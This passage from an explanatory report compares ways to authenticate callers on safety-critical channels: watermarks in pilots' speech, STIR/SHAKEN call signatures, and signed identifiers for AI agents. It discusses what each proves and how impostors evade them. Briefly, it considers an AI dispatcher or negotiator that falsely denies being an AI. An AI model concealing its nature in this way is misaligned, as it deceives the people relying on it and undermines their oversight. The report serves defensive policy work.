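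This procedure would work equally well against a human or an AI impostor, because controllers don't need to know which it is. But it starts only after somebody notices a false call. SKYbrary's *Unauthorised Use of ATC Frequency*, a guide for pilots and controllers, suggests that pilots be suspicious if an illogical instruction comes in a new voice. That clue would be less useful against software that can copy the real controller's voice, or on a frequency where the tower's AI uses a widely available synthetic voice.

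Asking for confirmation is still a good defence, since the real controller will usually hear the question, but it takes up airtime. If pilots confirmed 100 instructions an hour at four seconds each, they would use 400 seconds, or 11% of the hour. That may be acceptable during an attack but would be hard to sustain every day.

### What machine-readable marks can prove

Equipment could check some identities without using any airtime. The table compares three kinds of mark.

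| Mark | What a valid mark proves | Who can read it | Effect of a noisy analogue voice channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in a radio voice | Which aircraft or ground station sent the message, if the mark is hard to forge | Stations with a decoder | Noise can make the mark unreadable |
| Signature on a phone call | How far the caller's phone company vouches for the caller's right to use the number | Phone companies, and the person called if their company passes on the result | Noise has no effect, but older parts of the network can drop the signature |
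| Signed identifier for an AI agent | Who issued the identifier and, with the right safeguards, which agent it belongs to | Software that can check the issuer's signature | A signature on exact text can't be checked from the sound alone |

None of these marks proves that a speaker is human, or that what it says is true.

#### Watermarks in the pilot's voice

Hering (2003), working with Martin Hagmüller and Gernot Kubin, proposed hiding an aircraft's identity in the pilot's voice. When the pilot presses the transmit button, a small device adds a coded tag that listeners should barely notice, and the aircraft's existing radio sends it along with the speech. A decoder on the ground extracts the tag and highlights the aircraft on the controller's screen. Hofbauer (2004), in *Advanced Speech Watermarking for Secure Aircraft Identification*, thought the device might fit into the connector of a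 pilot's headset.

A later version, described in Hofbauer and Hering's *Noise Robust Speech Watermarking with Bit Synchronisation for the Aeronautical Radio*, puts the data in sounds such as "s" and "f". These sounds are mostly hiss, which the software replaces with an equally loud hiss that encodes ones and zeros. People hardly notice the change. Such sounds make up only about a third of English speech, so the amount of data depends on what the pilot says.

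An aircraft's identifier takes up to 36 bits, and a secure signature takes an estimated 100 to 150. In *Speech Watermarking and Air Traffic Control*, Hofbauer (2009) reported hiding data in speech at around 500 bits a second, and recovered it despite noise, filtering and changes in signal strength like those on real aircraft radios. At that rate, a 150-bit signature would take about 0.3 seconds.

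Noise is more likely to corrupt a long tag than a short one. If each bit had a 1% chance of arriving wrong, a 36-bit tag would arrive intact about 70% of the time, and a 150-bit signature only 22% of the time. Extra bits can correct some errors, but they make the tag longer, and a pilot who says only "Roger" may finish speaking before the whole tag has been sent.

Hofbauer and Hering describe three possible results of checking a message's signature. A correct signature means the message came from a trusted source. An incorrect one suggests an attack, such as somebody replaying an old recording. A missing signature might mean the message was too short, the radio reception was poor, or the sender had no working equipment.

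So an impostor can avoid sending an incorrect signature by sending none at all. Suppose pilots and controllers send 10,000 honest messages and an impostor sends one. If every honest station uses the system but 1% of signatures are unreadable, 101 messages will arrive without a readable signature, and only one of them will be false. If stations without the equipment send a fifth of the honest messages, that number rises to about 2,081, and nobody could treat all of those as attacks. Hofbauer and Hering therefore conclude that the system would deliver its full benefits only if every station had to use it.

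A tag without a secure signature is also easier to fake. It would expose an impostor with basic equipment, but a better-equipped one could copy the tower's tag.

The original proposal identifies the aircraft rather than the speaker, so a human pilot and an AI on the same flight would have the same tag. The AI's speech software could add one more bit to mark its messages. The operator would have to make sure this bit switched off when the human took over, or the human would be marked as an AI.

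#### Signed phone calls

On US phone networks, a system called STIR/SHAKEN helps phone companies detect callers who fake their number. The caller's phone company signs a digital record that travels with the call and gives it one of three grades. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains what they mean:

- **A:** the company knows the customer and has verified their link to the number.
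- **B:** it knows the customer, but has not verified the link to the number.
- **C:** it can't vouch for either, for example because the call came from abroad.

An AI agent calling from its operator's own number can legitimately get an A, just as a person can. According to a 2025 FCC fact sheet, the system can help people spot a fake number but doesn't identify the caller.

The grade is also only as reliable as the company that gives it. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 calls that used a faked number and an AI-generated imitation of Joe Biden's voice. The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that illegally faked the numbers of banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B.

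TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* reports that only 44.4% of calls still had a signature when they reached the receiving phone company. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, thinks older equipment along the route removes the signatures. A 911 centre therefore can't treat an unsigned call as fake. Phone companies may not block a 911 call unless they are certain it is unlawful, so a missing signature could at most prompt the dispatcher to ask another question.

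#### Signed identifiers for AI agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one chat session. The ID could include or link to the operator's name, safety certificates and past incidents. Different people could see different parts of it. A crew might see only the operator's name, while an investigator could also see the prompt.

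Suppose an AI negotiator presents an ID from Northern Freight. Chan and colleagues list four conditions that a supplier needs before trusting it:

1. Nobody changed the ID on the way.
2. Northern Freight really issued it.
3. It belongs to this AI, not to another one that copied it.
4. The supplier trusts Northern Freight to give accurate information.

A digital signature can deal with the first two. The third also requires a link between the ID and the agent's messages, and no signature can guarantee the fourth.

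*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype that makes such a link. For each message, it signs a record containing the operator's name, an expiry time, a single-use number and a fingerprint of the exact text. Changing "hold short" to "cross" would change the fingerprint, and software that stores the single-use numbers could reject a replayed message. But a valid signature doesn't show that the message is safe to follow.

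Digitally signing each message suits a trading or dispatch chat, where the recipient gets the same text that the agent sent. On an analogue radio, the recipient gets only sound, and a transcript with one wrong letter would fail the signature check. The agent could send the signed text over a separate data link or put a short ID in an audio watermark, but the listener would need new equipment for either.

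A valid ID may not show that an AI wrote the message. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a simple scripted program can use an agent's credentials, just as a program can use a person's account. A human dispatcher typing through the AI's system could also appear under its ID.

Chan and colleagues think AI systems without IDs should still be able to use services, and recommend only limited experiments for now. This is sensible while few agents have IDs, but it lets an impostor simply not present one. A safety-critical channel could eventually require an ID for routine messages, as long as people could still report an emergency without one.

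### Who could enforce the rule?

In aviation, the authority that approves an AI pilot could require it to pass an audit before approval and again after major updates. In the United States, this would be the FAA, which could also require controllers to report missing or false announcements. Finding an impostor is a separate task. For the Melbourne hoaxes, police brought in Australia's communications regulator to help locate the transmitter. After the Cincinnati call, the FAA said it would investigate only if there were more incidents, and might then refer the matter to the police. An aviation authority that wants to deter impostors should probably investigate after the first call.

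In dispatch, the ambulance service has the most direct control because it can refuse to buy a system that fails its tests. Its contract could require the supplier to keep logs, admit outside auditors and switch off the AI if it falsely denies being an AI. If the service built the AI itself, someone else should audit it. On phone lines, the FCC can remove a phone company from a database of more than 11,000 filings, which bars other companies from accepting calls directly from it, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). The penalty is severe, but it falls on the phone company that carried the calls, which may not be the AI's operator.

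In trading, exchanges and financial regulators already receive flags on algorithmic orders, so they could compare a sample of flags with trading firms' records. Negotiations by private chat are harder to police because no exchange monitors them. The EU's duty to inform people that they are dealing with an AI may apply, but Nair (2026) reports that the industry code on AI transparency leaves out the rules on when agents must identify themselves. A supplier who suspects that a negotiator is an unannounced AI may therefore have to complain to a regulator or write an identification clause into the next contract.
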